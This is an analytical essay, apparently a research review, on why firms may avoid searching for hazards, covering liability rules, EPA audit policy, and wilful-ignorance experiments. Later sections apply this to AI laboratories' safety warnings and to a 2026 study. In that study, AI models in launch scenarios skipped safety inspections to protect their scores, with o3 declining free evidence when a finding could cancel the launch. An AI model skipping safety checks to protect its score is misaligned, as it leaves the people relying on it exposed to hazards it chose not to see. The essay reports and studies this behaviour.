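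This problem doesn't arise with product defects, because whether a product is defective doesn't depend on what anyone believes about the firm. But that also means looking for defects doesn't deter them, so the firm gains from looking only if it can act on what it finds.

A related problem arises with both employees and products. A firm that reports an offence is certain to pay the lower fine, while a firm that keeps quiet may pay nothing. If an unreported offence has a 1/5 chance of being detected, the default fine must be at least 10h for a firm to prefer reporting and paying 2h.

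### Token investigations and selective reports

A firm might try to earn the lower fine with an investigation designed to find nothing. In the example with two hazards, this firm would be no easier to catch than one that hadn't looked. It would have a 15% chance of paying 3,333 for a hazard, or 500 on average. Overall, it would expect to pay 100 in fines, plus the cost of the sham investigation. A real search would cost it an average of 125, including any repair and fines, so the firm would prefer the sham if it cost less than 25.

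Token investigations would therefore undo the remedy, but the public would be no less safe than under the single fine of 3,333, when the firm didn't search either. The same is true if fines depend on documents. If a firm had a revealing document as often as firms that really investigate, and was no easier to catch than before, its expected fine would again be half the harm.

How often firms would get away with this depends on how well outsiders can judge an investigation. Arlen and Kraakman think courts can usually establish whether a firm investigated or reported an offence. A court can also check a brokerage's library of recordings to see whether it taped all its phone calls. But they accept that human effort is harder to judge than the presence of recording equipment, and that it is less clear what counts as adequate monitoring when firms in an industry use different methods. Scientific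 research into an unfamiliar hazard would be hard to judge for both reasons.

According to *Organizational Misconduct*, US courts and agencies typically ask whether an organisation had internal structures "ostensibly designed" to detect and discourage wrongdoing. This is some reason to worry about how courts apply penalties that depend on investigation, because a firm can set up such structures without wanting them to work.

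Arlen and Kraakman suggest that regulators inspect the monitoring programmes of firms that may be unable to pay large fines, and penalise any shortcomings before anything goes wrong. In later work, Arlen argues that company directors should have more precise duties to obtain information about violations and oversee investigations into them, even when shareholders might profit from the crime.

If fines depend on disclosure, Pfaff and Sanchirico expect some firms to report their less serious hazards, hoping to distract inspectors from the worst ones. Suppose a firm finds one hazard with harm of 100 and another with harm of 1,000, and neither is worth repairing. Reporting both would cost it 1,100. If reporting only the small one lowered the chance that inspectors found the large one from 30% to 10%, the firm would expect to pay 100 for the small one and 667 for the large one, so it would hide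 the large one.

A firm that never investigated might invent a moderate hazard for the same reason. Pfaff and Sanchirico consider false reports a greater danger than false documents, because a false claim costs a firm nothing. Their disclosure rule therefore needs a regulator that can check reports, and such a regulator may know nearly enough to judge the investigation directly.

### Immunity and prevention

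By 2000, 21 US states had instead passed laws that limited the use of environmental audits in court, and some also gave firms immunity for violations they found and corrected.

Pfaff and Sanchirico's two equations show when keeping audits out of court is the right policy. Suppose an investigation creates a new way to catch the firm but leaves the chance of catching it by other means at 15%. The solution is then for the firm to pay nothing (D = 0) if the regulator catches it through its own documents, and 6.7 times the harm (N = h/0.15) if the regulator catches it any other way. Without the higher penalty, the firm would expect to pay much less than the harm it does.

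Arlen and Kraakman doubt that such a rule would work. If the authorities could use a firm's findings against its employees but not against the firm, few firms would believe that officials could ignore the findings when dealing with the firm. If the authorities could not use the findings against anyone, the employees responsible would escape too. Fines would also have to be very large, since the authorities would have to catch firms without the best evidence.

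Immunity may also weaken a firm's reasons to prevent hazards. Suppose that, before production begins, the firm could spend 60 on a design that ruled out the hazard that costs 1,500 to repair. The design would be worth 100 to society. The firm would choose it if it expected to pay for the harm, but not if it owed nothing for any hazard it had found and reported.

The legal scholar David Dana made a version of this objection, arguing that protecting audits would lead firms to shift resources from prevention to auditing. Arlen and Kraakman reply that firms audit too little, so more auditing would be good, and that firms would still invest properly in prevention if they expected to pay for all the harm. Pfaff and Sanchirico similarly answer that regulators can encourage investigation by raising fines for firms that don't look, without letting off the firms that do. Both replies are right in principle,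 but they depend on high fines, which some firms can't pay. Where such fines are impossible, a regulator may have to give up some prevention to get more search.

Stafford (2008), in *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime*, reviews models in which lower fines for self-reporting lead firms to take less care at the start. Her own model adds another possible reward for self-reporting, fewer future inspections. This encourages firms to look for accidental violations and report them, but under reasonable conditions it may also lead them to commit more deliberate ones.

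The limited evidence fits this distinction. Guerrero and Innes studied industries in different US states from 1989 to 2003. They found that protecting audit documents and granting limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution, which they attribute to more auditing. More sweeping immunity increased pollution, which they attribute to weaker prevention.

### Whether the regulator will inspect

All of these rules require a credible threat of inspection, which costs the regulator money even though it doesn't have to inspect firms that confess. Pfaff and Sanchirico compare this to the cost of keeping an army in peacetime. They add that some firms will have good reasons not to investigate, for instance because a search would cost too much. These firms have nothing to report, so the regulator has to keep inspecting them.

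Friesen calculates how many inspections this takes. Suppose the regulator inspects a share s of the firms that report nothing, and an inspection finds a hazard, if there is one, with probability f. The firm then has to repair the hazard and pay a fine F. A firm that finds, repairs and reports a hazard pays no fine. If the chance of a hazard is p, firms will investigate only if

s f (F + C) ≥ C + k/p.

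The right-hand side is the same threshold that determined whether a firm with limited liability would search. In the original example, with only the hazard that costs 200 to repair, the threshold is 250. If the largest possible fine is 800 and inspectors find half of all hazards, the regulator has to inspect half of the silent firms.

If an inspection costs m, the average cost to society per firm is 25 + 0.45m, with 5 for the search, 20 for repairs and 0.45m for inspections. Without any searches or inspections, expected harm would be 100, so encouraging firms to investigate is worthwhile only if an inspection costs less than about 167. Friesen concludes more generally that regulators shouldn't encourage self-auditing when inspections are expensive compared with the harm they prevent. This limits how far firms can take over work that regulators can't afford.

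These figures assume that the regulator announces how often it will inspect and keeps its word. It may be tempted to inspect less. If every firm investigated, repaired its hazards and reported them, the firms that reported nothing would have no hazards, so inspecting them would waste money. But without those inspections, firms would stop investigating.

According to Stafford's summary, *The social welfare implications of industry self-auditing* (Friesen, 2006) found that firms generally investigate only some of the time, that the regulator still has to inspect, and that firms and the regulator may duplicate each other's work.

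Suppose that, in the example, an inspection costs 20 and the regulator decides whether to inspect only after seeing which firms have reported. Inspecting a silent firm is worthwhile only if there is at least a 5% chance that it has a hazard, which requires that about 47% of all firms have not investigated. The other 53% investigate, and the average cost to society is about 61 per firm, compared with 34 if the regulator could commit in advance. If inspections cost more than 40, a regulator that couldn't commit would never inspect, and no firm would investigate.

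A legislature could solve this by fixing the number of inspections in law and paying for them. A regulator that deals with the same firms for years may also be able to build a reputation for inspecting. Wagner and Knoepfle (2021) study such a relationship in *Relational enforcement* and find that the regulator does best to inspect at regular intervals and suspend inspections while the firm is reporting that it doesn't comply.

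## What changes when rivals learn from a finding

Competitors react to what a firm finds, as do customers, courts and regulators. They may take a hazard as a sign that the firm has pulled ahead, and hurry to catch up. They may also use the finding to avoid the same hazard without paying for the research. Either reaction can give a firm less reason to search than the earlier models suggest.

### Warnings that reveal progress

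When Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos, it announced that the model had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and started a project to help defenders fix them. Competitors could also infer from the announcement that Anthropic had built a model able to find such flaws. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) uses this case to motivate a model of the dilemma, but notes that public records can't show whether the announcement changed any competitor's plans.

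An AI laboratory has finished a safety evaluation. It knows whether it has verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability and whether its research is advanced. If it has the evidence, it can publish a warning or stay silent. A warning proves that the hazard exists, so defenders take precautions, but the warning doesn't directly reveal whether the laboratory's research is advanced. A rival sees whether the laboratory has published a warning, then either keeps its planned pace or accelerates.

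The laboratory's gain from issuing a warning is

b − k − Kx.

Here b is the laboratory's return from reporting, which includes a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it and any outside reward. The cost of preparing the warning is k, which varies and which only the laboratory knows. The chance that the rival accelerates after a warning is x, and K is the laboratory's loss if that happens. K equals K₁ for an advanced laboratory and a smaller K₀ for any other, because an advanced laboratory has a more valuable lead to protect.

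After a warning, the rival gains v − c − h by accelerating. The commercial benefit v is v₁ if the laboratory is advanced and v₀ if it isn't, with v₁ larger as long as the rival can still catch up. The ordinary cost of accelerating is c, and h is the added risk of rushing ahead when there is a proven hazard. Acceleration therefore pays only if the chance that the laboratory is advanced is at least

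u = (c + h − v₀)/(v₁ − v₀).

In Ding's numerical example, v₁ = 10, v₀ = 0 and c = h = 3, so u is 60%. Advanced laboratories produce 70% of all dangerous findings. The losses K₁ and K₀ are 3 and 1, the return from reporting is 4, and the cost of a warning is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12.

If the rival never reacted, every laboratory would publish a third of its dangerous findings. Advanced laboratories would then issue 70% of those warnings, and the rival would want to accelerate. But if the rival always accelerated, advanced laboratories would warn only when the cost was below 1, while other laboratories would warn when it was below 3. Only 44% of warnings would then come from advanced laboratories, too few to make acceleration worthwhile.

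In equilibrium, advanced laboratories publish 18% of their dangerous findings and less advanced ones publish 28%. As a result, 60% of warnings come from advanced laboratories, which leaves the rival indifferent between accelerating and not. It accelerates after 61% of warnings. If preparing a warning costs 3, an advanced laboratory stays silent on evidence that a less advanced one would publish.

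More generally, let q be the share of dangerous findings that come from advanced laboratories. If q is no more than u, the rival never accelerates. Otherwise

x = min(1, b/b†), where b† = K₁ + (1 − q)u(K₁ − K₀)/(q − u).

In the example b† is 6.6, and 4/6.6 is 61%.

When b is no more than K₀, the model also has an equilibrium in which no laboratory warns, because the rival would assume that any warning came from an advanced laboratory. Ding considers this belief implausible, since less advanced laboratories have more to gain from warning.

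### Paying laboratories to warn

In the example, the precautions that follow a warning lower the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, while the rival's acceleration raises it by 4. A warning therefore makes an accident less likely only if the rival accelerates less than 75% of the time.

Without a subsidy, this condition always holds. The laboratory's only reason to warn is to make an accident less likely, so it wouldn't pay for a warning that made one more likely. This reasoning assumes that the laboratory and its rival are exposed to the same accident. It could fail if the warning protected the laboratory's own users while the rival's acceleration endangered other people.

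A subsidy gives laboratories another reason to warn.

| Subsidy | Return from reporting (b) | Dangerous findings published | Warnings followed by acceleration | Change in chance of an accident (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 4% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 2.475 | 13% | 37.5% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 4 | 21% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 7 | 38% | 100% | +0.077 |

Until acceleration becomes certain, the number of warnings and the chance that each one leads to acceleration both rise in proportion to b. The change in accident risk is therefore proportional to

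b(0.04b/6.6 − 0.03).

At first, the extra warnings reduce the risk, which is lowest when b is 2.475. Once b passes 4.95, the warnings do more harm than good.

Even the best subsidy reduces the chance of an accident only slightly here. If laboratories published every dangerous finding and the rival never reacted, the chance would fall by 0.6 percentage points, about fifteen times as much as with the best subsidy. A subsidy reduces the risk only because the laboratory would lose just 25 in an accident. If it would lose more than 140, any subsidy would increase the risk.

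A regulator could easily miss the harm from a large subsidy. In the first three rows of the table, 60% of warnings come from advanced laboratories, and every warning is accurate. Only the rival's behaviour gets worse. (If rivals differ in how much it costs them to accelerate, the share of advanced laboratories rises slightly with the subsidy.)

A confidential channel works much better in this model. It lets laboratories report to a smaller group of defenders without the rival knowing. Such a report lowers the chance of an accident by 2 percentage points rather than 3, and is worth 3.75 to the laboratory rather than 4. With the subsidy still at 3.25, the share of public warnings that lead to acceleration falls from 61% to about 8%.

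The reason is that an advanced laboratory gives up only 0.25 by reporting confidentially and avoids an expected loss of 3x. If x were more than 0.25/3, or 8.3%, every advanced laboratory would use the confidential channel. Public warnings would then come only from less advanced laboratories, and the rival would have no reason to chase them. In equilibrium, about a third of the advanced laboratories that report do so confidentially. Laboratories of both kinds now report nearly a third of their dangerous findings, and the reduction in accident risk grows from 0.024 to 0.159 percentage points.

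Laboratories would ignore the channel if it reached too few defenders. In the example, advanced laboratories use it only if a confidential report is worth at least 2.2 to them. The channel also has to be secure, because a leak would alert the rival just as a public warning does.

### The effect on search

Ding's model starts after the evaluation, so any conclusion about search is an inference. A laboratory that expects to lose its lead because of a finding has less reason to look for one. If the rival never reacted, a dangerous finding would be worth an average of 0.67 to any laboratory in the example, after subtracting the cost of preparing a warning. The rival's reaction lowers that value to 0.48 for a less advanced laboratory and 0.20 for an advanced one. Under Ding's assumptions, an evaluation is also much more likely to reveal a hazard at an advanced laboratory (64%) than at a less advanced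 one (8%).

These values are still positive because the laboratory can keep quiet. If it had to publish its findings, the rival would accelerate after every warning, since 70% of those warnings would come from advanced laboratories. An advanced laboratory would then lose 3 each time it found a hazard, and could avoid the loss only by not looking. This problem would partly correct itself, because if advanced laboratories searched less, fewer findings would come from them and the rival would have less reason to accelerate.

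Losing a lead could also change the result of the original worked example. There, the firm had a one-in-ten chance of finding the hazard, and it gained 3 from searching when it had a duty to act and a clean result was worth 20. If finding the hazard also let a rival overtake the firm, and this cost the firm more than 30, it would no longer search.

Strict liability is more robust when rivals learn from a finding. A firm that paid for all the harm, and gained nothing from a clean result, would still search unless losing its lead cost it more than 750. But its rival gains most of the sales the firm loses, so society loses less than the firm does. Making the firm pay for harm therefore no longer gives it exactly the right incentive to search.

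### Findings that rivals would not chase

In Ding's model, the rival accelerates only if the hazard is a strong enough sign of progress worth chasing. If the added risk of rushing ahead were 4 instead of 3, u would rise to 70% and the rival would never accelerate. News of progress could even discourage a rival that had no hope of catching up.

Evidence that a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend, may not meet this condition. Customers will pay for a model that finds software flaws, but not for one that deceives its users. A rival that trains its models in a similar way may also have the same problem, which makes rushing ahead riskier. However, Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that more capable models are more likely to pursue unintended goals. If so, misalignment would be some evidence of progress, though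 perhaps not enough to attract pursuit. A pause caused by the finding would still help a rival, whatever the rival inferred from the finding itself.

A little experimental evidence suggests that people take more risks when they fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people repeatedly choose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps that raised their own risk of a setback. People were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so. The effect of falling behind was less certain. It was statistically significant in one of the two full analyses (p = 0.048) but not the other (p = 0.113). Both results came from exploratory work done after the data had failed to support the preregistered predictions. The players could see who was ahead, whereas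 Ding's rival has to guess.

Although secrecy about hazards may help, secrecy about capabilities can make a race worse. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that share the risk of a disaster and continually adjust how fast they develop. They find that mutual restraint is harder to sustain if new capabilities stay hidden until deployment, because a firm that speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Gan similarly finds that if every laboratory published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Gan acknowledges that laboratories actually publish late and keep some research private. Some models give the opposite result. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more information increases the danger.

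Ding's example suggests one reason for the disagreement. If the rival already knew which laboratories were advanced, it would speed up to catch them whether or not they issued warnings. Advanced laboratories would lose nothing by warning, so they would warn as often as the others. But the rival would speed up 22% of the time, compared with less than 3% when it has to rely on warnings. Openness about capabilities would lead to more warnings and much more racing, unless the laboratories could also sustain the kind of restraint that Fudenberg and Koh describe.

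### Findings that help rivals

A rival may also benefit from a finding it did nothing to produce. Suppose two firms sell products with the same design, so a search by either would reveal whether both have the hazard in the base example. Both are strictly liable, so the information is worth 80 to each. The search costs 60, and the result becomes public.

A search would leave the two firms 100 better off in total. But a firm gains only 20 if it pays for the search, and 80 if the other firm does. One may search while the other waits. If they can't coordinate, each searches with 25% probability, and 56% of the time neither does. If the search cost 100, neither firm would pay for it, although the information would be worth 160 to them together.

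*Duopoly insurers' incentives for data quality* (2023) similarly finds that when two insurers share their data on cyber risk, at most one of them invests in improving the data. Sharing the cost of research would solve this problem, but a firm's rival could still use the finding to overtake it.

The best evidence on how firms respond to news of their competitors' hazards comes from medical devices. For about twenty years, the US Food and Drug Administration let some manufacturers report injuries and malfunctions to a database it kept private. In 2019, after journalists revealed the programme, the agency ended it and released 6 million reports covering 102 types of device. Its public database received 9 million reports over the same period, covering more than 4,000 types.

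Kao and Cunningham estimated the 17% fall in innovation by comparing these device types with others before and after the release. The fall was smaller for devices without close substitutes.

Kao and Cunningham attribute the fall in applications mainly to news about competitors' products, rather than to firms losing the ability to hide their own problems, for reasons they give in an earlier draft from 2025. The agency began withdrawing permission for private reporting in 2017, two years before it released the old reports. Across whole markets, applications for new devices barely changed when the withdrawal began, but fell sharply after the release. Firms with their own private reports cut back after 2017, while firms whose competitors had such reports cut back after 2019. Applications also fell for technologically related devices that had no private reports.

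The results for individual firms are less clear. A firm's chance of applying for a new device in a given market and year averaged 4.3%. In affected markets, it fell by 1.1 percentage points after the withdrawal began and by a further 1.6 points after the release. Losing the ability to hide bad news may therefore have mattered more than it seems from the market totals.

The broad decline that Kao and Cunningham found is easier to explain by manufacturers learning about the risks of a shared technology than by lawsuits. Galasso and Luo (2026), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, find that public information about injuries substantially affects the likelihood of litigation over medical devices, but the decline in innovation they link to litigation doesn't spread to other categories of device.

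These manufacturers mostly pulled back, the opposite of how Ding's rival reacted. This makes sense, because a report that a competitor's implant has injured patients is a poor sign of technical progress and a good reason to doubt the technology. A firm might gain from publishing such a finding if its rivals then left the market. But Kao and Cunningham measured new products rather than safety research, so their results can't show whether manufacturers searched less for hazards because competitors would see the findings.

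The fall in innovation did not necessarily harm patients either, because the devices that firms did introduce were safer and of higher quality, and some of the abandoned projects may have repeated a competitor's mistakes. It is less clear whether the new devices were more inventive. The 2025 draft described new devices from firms entering the affected markets as more novel, while the 2026 version describes the new devices as more incremental.

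## Evidence on whether firms, people and AI models avoid costly knowledge

The central claim of the economic models is that a firm searches less when it expects a finding to cost it more. This is hard to test directly because hardly anyone records the searches that firms decide against, so researchers have mostly studied the problems that firms chose to report. They have also run experiments to observe whether people, and more recently AI models, choose to look.

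### A discount for finding violations

In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its audit policy, which reduces penalties for firms that find and report their own violations. *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?* (Stafford 2005) describes the terms. If a facility finds a violation through a documented audit, discloses it and corrects it within 60 days, the EPA can waive the whole penalty except for whatever the facility gained by breaking the rule. For example, a plant that skipped a year of daily sampling can't take those samples later, so it has to pay what it saved. If a facility discovers the violation in some other way, the EPA takes off only 75%. The larger reduction for audits rewards the search itself, much as Pfaff and Sanchirico's proposed fines do.

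The policy doesn't cover repeated violations, criminal activity or anything that presents a "serious or imminent harm" to health or the environment. Firms therefore get no discount for the most dangerous hazards, where a failure to search matters most. The EPA also refused to promise never to use audit reports against the firms that wrote them.

Pfaff and Sanchirico followed their theoretical work with a 2004 study of the policy. According to Stafford, they compared violations that firms disclosed between 1994 and 1999 with violations in general, measuring seriousness by the fine before any discount. The typical disclosed violation was minor, such as failing to send the EPA a required report. Murphy and Stranlund (2005), in *An Investigation of Voluntary Discovery and Disclosure of Environmental Violations*, describe the study as evidence that the policy encouraged firms to find and disclose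 violations, though less serious ones than the EPA uncovered itself.

It is hard to tell from this whether firms avoided looking for serious violations. Suppose that, out of 100 plants, 40 have missing paperwork and 10 have a leaking tank. The EPA receives the same 40 minor disclosures whether every plant checks only its paperwork, or every plant checks both and the ten with leaks don't report them. Firms have avoided knowledge only in the first case, where a higher penalty for not looking would help. In the second case, the EPA would need to make it riskier not to report a known leak.

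The exclusion for serious harm encourages both kinds of behaviour. Inspectors may also focus on plants where they expect serious violations. The violations they find would then be more serious on average than the ones firms disclose, even if firms searched thoroughly and reported everything.

### Whether firms that audit themselves break fewer rules

Lower penalties might make firms less careful. Stafford looked for this effect at about 9,500 facilities that produced or handled large amounts of hazardous waste between 1992 and 2001. Regulators learn about violations only where they inspect, and they tend to inspect where they expect violations. She therefore estimated the chance of an inspection and the chance of a violation together.

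Many states also had laws that protected audit documents (audit privilege) or gave immunity for violations found in an audit. Some had self-policing policies, which reduced penalties for violations that facilities disclosed, generally without requiring an audit. The table gives Stafford's estimates for a typical facility. Each row adds one policy to those above it.

| Policies in force | Chance of inspection in a year | Chance of a violation in a year |
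|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 21% |
| Federal audit policy | 31% | 18% |
| State audit privilege as well | 28% | 15% |
| State immunity as well | 32% | 16% |
| State self-policing policy as well | 22% | 12% |

Stafford concludes that there is little reason to think these policies made compliance worse. Whether the federal policy improved compliance is less certain, because it took effect everywhere at once and other changes in the mid-1990s could explain the fall from 21% to 18%. The policy had a statistically significant effect of its own in only two of the EPA's ten regions, and violations rose in one and fell in the other.

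State audit privilege bears more directly on the economic models because it makes unfavorable findings in a firm's files less damaging to the firm. With privilege, the estimated chance of a violation fell by 3 percentage points even though inspectors came less often. This is consistent with firms searching more when the authorities can't use the results, and it agrees with Guerrero and Innes's finding that privilege tended to reduce toxic pollution.

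But Stafford had no data on how much any facility searched. Her data also leave out violations that firms disclosed under the federal policy, so some of the fall in violations might come from firms reporting problems before an inspector arrived rather than having fewer problems.

Studies that tried to measure auditing itself disagree on whether it improves compliance. *Firm Decision-making Structure and Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Evans, Liu and Stafford, 2012) discusses two from 2011. Khanna and Widyawati found that plants owned by S&P 500 firms complied better with air pollution rules if the parent company reported having an audit programme. Evans, Liu and Stafford found that audits had no significant effect on long-term compliance with hazardous waste rules in Michigan.

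The two studies covered different kinds of pollution and different lengths of time, and one measured auditing at the parent company and the other at the individual plant. To see whether this difference in measurement mattered, Evans and colleagues examined 171 firms that each owned several plants in Michigan. At 155 of them, either every plant had announced an audit between 1998 and 2003 or none had. This suggests that headquarters may often decide whether to audit, though similar plants could also reach the same decision separately.

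Evans and colleagues' estimate of the effect of auditing on compliance changed when they accounted for how firms make decisions. One possible reason is that a careful head office might both order audits and insist on better equipment, so its plants would comply better than others even if the audits found nothing.

### Searches that leave no record

The EPA doesn't require firms to say whether they have an audit programme, and its records of disclosures are incomplete. Stafford notes that the agency only had to publish cases it had settled, and settling could take several years. Regulators sometimes dropped a case because the firm qualified for a full waiver. The EPA's office for six Midwestern states listed 31 disclosures on its website, but only 7 appeared in the national records.

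Better record-keeping would fix that problem, but it wouldn't show when firms chose not to search. A plant that has disclosed nothing may have searched and found nothing, found something and hidden it, or never looked. The research on withheld medical device reports has the same gap.

Michigan's records are a partial exception. A plant there had to notify the state before an audit if it wanted immunity for what it found, so Evans and colleagues could see which plants had announced audits. A notice gives the general scope of an audit, but not how thorough it was. A plant that filed no notice might still have audited itself without seeking immunity.

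Ideally, researchers would measure how hard many similar firms search, then change the consequences of a finding for some of them. None of these studies does this. Their results fit the idea that firms search more when the consequences of a finding are milder, but most would also fit if firms searched as much as before and only reported more of what they found.

### Paying to find out

In experiments, researchers can see who declined to look. Murphy and Stranlund had 180 students act as firms. Each student chose the chance of having an accident, from 5% to 95%, and earned more by accepting a higher chance. An inspector checked for an accident 60% of the time and imposed a $2.50 fine if there had been one, so an undisclosed accident cost a student $1.50 on average.

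In some versions, students could disclose an accident and pay a lower fine. They sometimes learned for free whether they'd had an accident, and sometimes had to pay $0.20 to find out.

| Fine for a disclosed accident | Students who disclosed, free knowledge | Students who paid to find out and disclosed | Expected accidents, free knowledge | Expected accidents, costly knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
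| $2.35 | 38 | – | 83 | – |
| $1.50 | 79 | 66 | 91 | 86 |
| $0.97 | 117 | 94 | 112 | 99 |
| $0.60 | – | 134 | – | 119 |

When the fine for a disclosed accident was cut from $1.50 to $0.60, the number of students who paid to find out whether they had had one rose from 66 to 134. With a fine of $0.97, charging students $0.20 to look reduced the number who disclosed from 117 to 94. Both results support the economic models, although 66 students paid to look even when disclosure saved them nothing on average. They may have preferred a certain fine to the risk of a larger one.

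Lower fines for disclosure also made students less careful. The expected number of accidents was 92 when students had no chance to disclose, and 119 when knowledge was costly and the fine for disclosure was $0.60. Students who planned to disclose at that fine accepted a 72% chance of an accident, compared with 48% for the others. Critics of immunity for self-audits had warned of this loss of prevention. Murphy and Stranlund find no general case for or against such policies, because the result depends on the harm from violations and on what inspections, penalties and audits cost.

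The experiment leaves out firms' fear that looking will make them easier to catch, since students who paid to find out faced no extra risk of detection. Murphy and Stranlund suggest that their design could test this fear. They described the event to students only as an accident, with no victims, so students had no moral reason to look or to avoid looking.

### People who could learn whether they were hurting someone

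*Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) reports the best-known experiment on avoiding knowledge about other people. One person chooses between option A, which pays them $6, and option B, which pays them $5. In half of all cases, A pays a second person $1 and B pays that person $5, so the two people's interests conflict. In the other half, A is better for both.

When people knew that their interests conflicted with the other person's, 74% gave up a dollar and chose B. In another version, they had to click a button to learn what the other person would receive. Clicking was free, but 44% didn't do it. Among people in this version whose interests did conflict with the other person's, only 37% chose B.

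Clicking takes a little effort and delays the end of the game, so some people might have avoided it for that reason alone. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, removed this difference by making people open one of two folders, only one of which revealed the other person's payments. The experimenters also arranged the payments so that they couldn't tell who had chosen what. Even so, 53% opened the folder that kept them ignorant. When interests conflicted, 22% chose B, compared with 78% when people couldn't avoid knowing. The study was small, with 54 students, only half of whom made choices.

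*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu and colleagues, 2023), a review of 56 comparisons involving 6,531 people, found that 40% avoided information they could easily have obtained. Having the chance to avoid it reduced altruistic choices by 15.6 percentage points. All the studies took place online or in laboratories in the United States or Western Europe, according to James Sliwa's summary for the American Psychological Association.

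Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, report that the rate ranged from 16% to 73% across 14 studies that used versions of this game. They also cite experiments in Norway, and others involving donations or trust, in which people didn't use ignorance as an excuse.

### Excuses, laziness and confusion

People in the game don't have to act on what they learn. They can choose A even after discovering that it leaves the other person with $1. Good's theorem therefore seems to apply, and free information shouldn't make them worse off. If they deliberately avoid it, the knowledge itself must be unpleasant. The usual explanation is that people want to think well of themselves, and it is easier to take the extra dollar without knowing that doing so leaves the other person with less.

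Researchers have often measured this motive by comparing the share of people who avoid the information with the share who choose selfishly when they already have it. In the original experiment, 44% avoided the information but only 26% were selfish when informed. The difference suggests that at least 18% of people would have been fair if they had known, but stayed ignorant so that they wouldn't have to be fair.

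But some of them may not have bothered to click. Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, tested this with 4,626 people in four studies. In some versions, the person choosing earned nothing from either option and decided how much two other people would receive. There was no selfish choice to make, so staying ignorant could not serve as an excuse for one.

In the first study, avoidance fell from 67% to 55%. Across all four studies, Exley and Kessler attribute between 19% and 34% of avoidance to concern about self-image. Using the usual method, they would have attributed more than 50% to this concern in each of the three studies where they could compare the methods.

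Exley and Kessler then changed the payments so that one option was never worse for anybody. Between 43% and 47% of people still didn't look, though looking was free and could only help someone. Making people say whether they wanted the information before they could choose an option cut avoidance from 47% to 25%. Exley and Kessler suggest that laziness, inattention and confusion explain much of the remaining avoidance. People didn't seem indifferent, because 92% picked the better option for the other person when they already had the information.

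These results make it harder to infer a motive from ignorance alone, but they don't show that the strategic motive is unimportant. Grossman and Hua report that people avoid information less when it is cheaper and when being fair would cost them less. The second effect resembles the way firms are more willing to search when a repair is cheap. They also report that people usually make the effort to look when ignorance wouldn't give them an excuse, which laziness doesn't easily explain.

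People may also avoid knowledge because of how others would react. Grossman and Hua cite an experiment by Bartling, Engl and Weber in which ignorance protected people from blame. A firm has a similar advantage if a court judges it only by what it actually knew.

The experiments show that people sometimes avoid free knowledge about harm to others, even without any legal penalty for knowing. The stakes were only a few dollars, though, and each person decided alone. Companies have lawyers, written procedures and much more to lose from an accident. They may also have employees who never thought of running a test, a possibility the economic models leave out. If inattention is common in firms too, requiring a manager to record a decision on whether to run a particular test might lead firms to run some of the tests they now skip, without any change in penalties.

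### AI models that can choose whether to look

AI models now do part of their developers' research, so they too may have to decide whether to run a safety check. Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, studied this choice in 900 scenarios, using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

In each scenario, the AI model played a professional about to launch a system, such as a clinical director with a new tool for emergency triage. It could inspect safety evidence first or launch straight away. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and a cancelled or delayed launch earned nothing. Tafveez varied the chance that an inspection would reveal a problem, how serious such problems tended to be, the cost of inspecting, and whether the evidence was a named report or a collection of old records.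 Each AI model faced every scenario five times.

When a report was directly available, Opus 4.8 inspected it 96% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 72%, GPT-5.5 68% and o3 48%. A lower rate isn't necessarily worse. If every problem would make the launch fail, an inspection saves 150 points whenever there is a problem. It is therefore worth 15 points on average if the chance of a problem is 10%, and 105 points if the chance is 70%. If inspecting deducts 60 points, an AI model maximizing its expected score should inspect only in the second case.

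The AI models responded much less to this probability than such a calculation would suggest. Raising it from 10% to 70% increased inspection by at most 21 percentage points. Seriousness mattered far more. o3 inspected 15% of the time when problems were likely to be negligible and 89% when they were likely to be most serious. (The most serious problem was also of a different kind, a bias against a protected group that could lead to legal trouble.)

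The AI models that looked usually acted on what they found. They halted the launch in 88% to 100% of cases where a finding called for it. o3 launched without a fix much more often because it had not looked than because it had ignored a serious finding.

### The cost of looking and the cost of knowing

Tafveez ran a second test, on 50 scenarios, to separate the cost of an inspection from the consequences of finding something. The inspection was either free or cost 60 points. In some versions the AI model did not have to act on the results. In others it had to fix any problem before launch, and in some of those the instructions included a warning that this might delay or cancel the project.

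| Share of runs with an inspection | Free, no duty | Free, duty to fix and possible cancellation | Costs 60 points, no duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 90% | 32% |

Putting a price on inspection made every AI model inspect less. A duty to fix what they found, combined with possible cancellation, reduced inspection a lot for o3 and slightly for Sonnet 4.6. When Tafveez kept the duty but dropped the warning about cancellation, inspection recovered to 86% for o3 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. He concludes that the models avoided inspecting mostly to protect their scores, and generally not to escape the duty, which he sees as evidence against strategic ignorance as an explanation.

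That conclusion depends on what strategic ignorance means. In the economic models, a duty to act discourages search only because acting is expensive. Fixing a problem in these scenarios reduced the score only if it delayed or cancelled the launch, so the threat of cancellation corresponds to the remedy cost. When that threat was present, o3 turned down free evidence in 60% of runs. A firm in the worked example also turns down free evidence when it would have to make a repair that costs more than it expects to pay for the harm.

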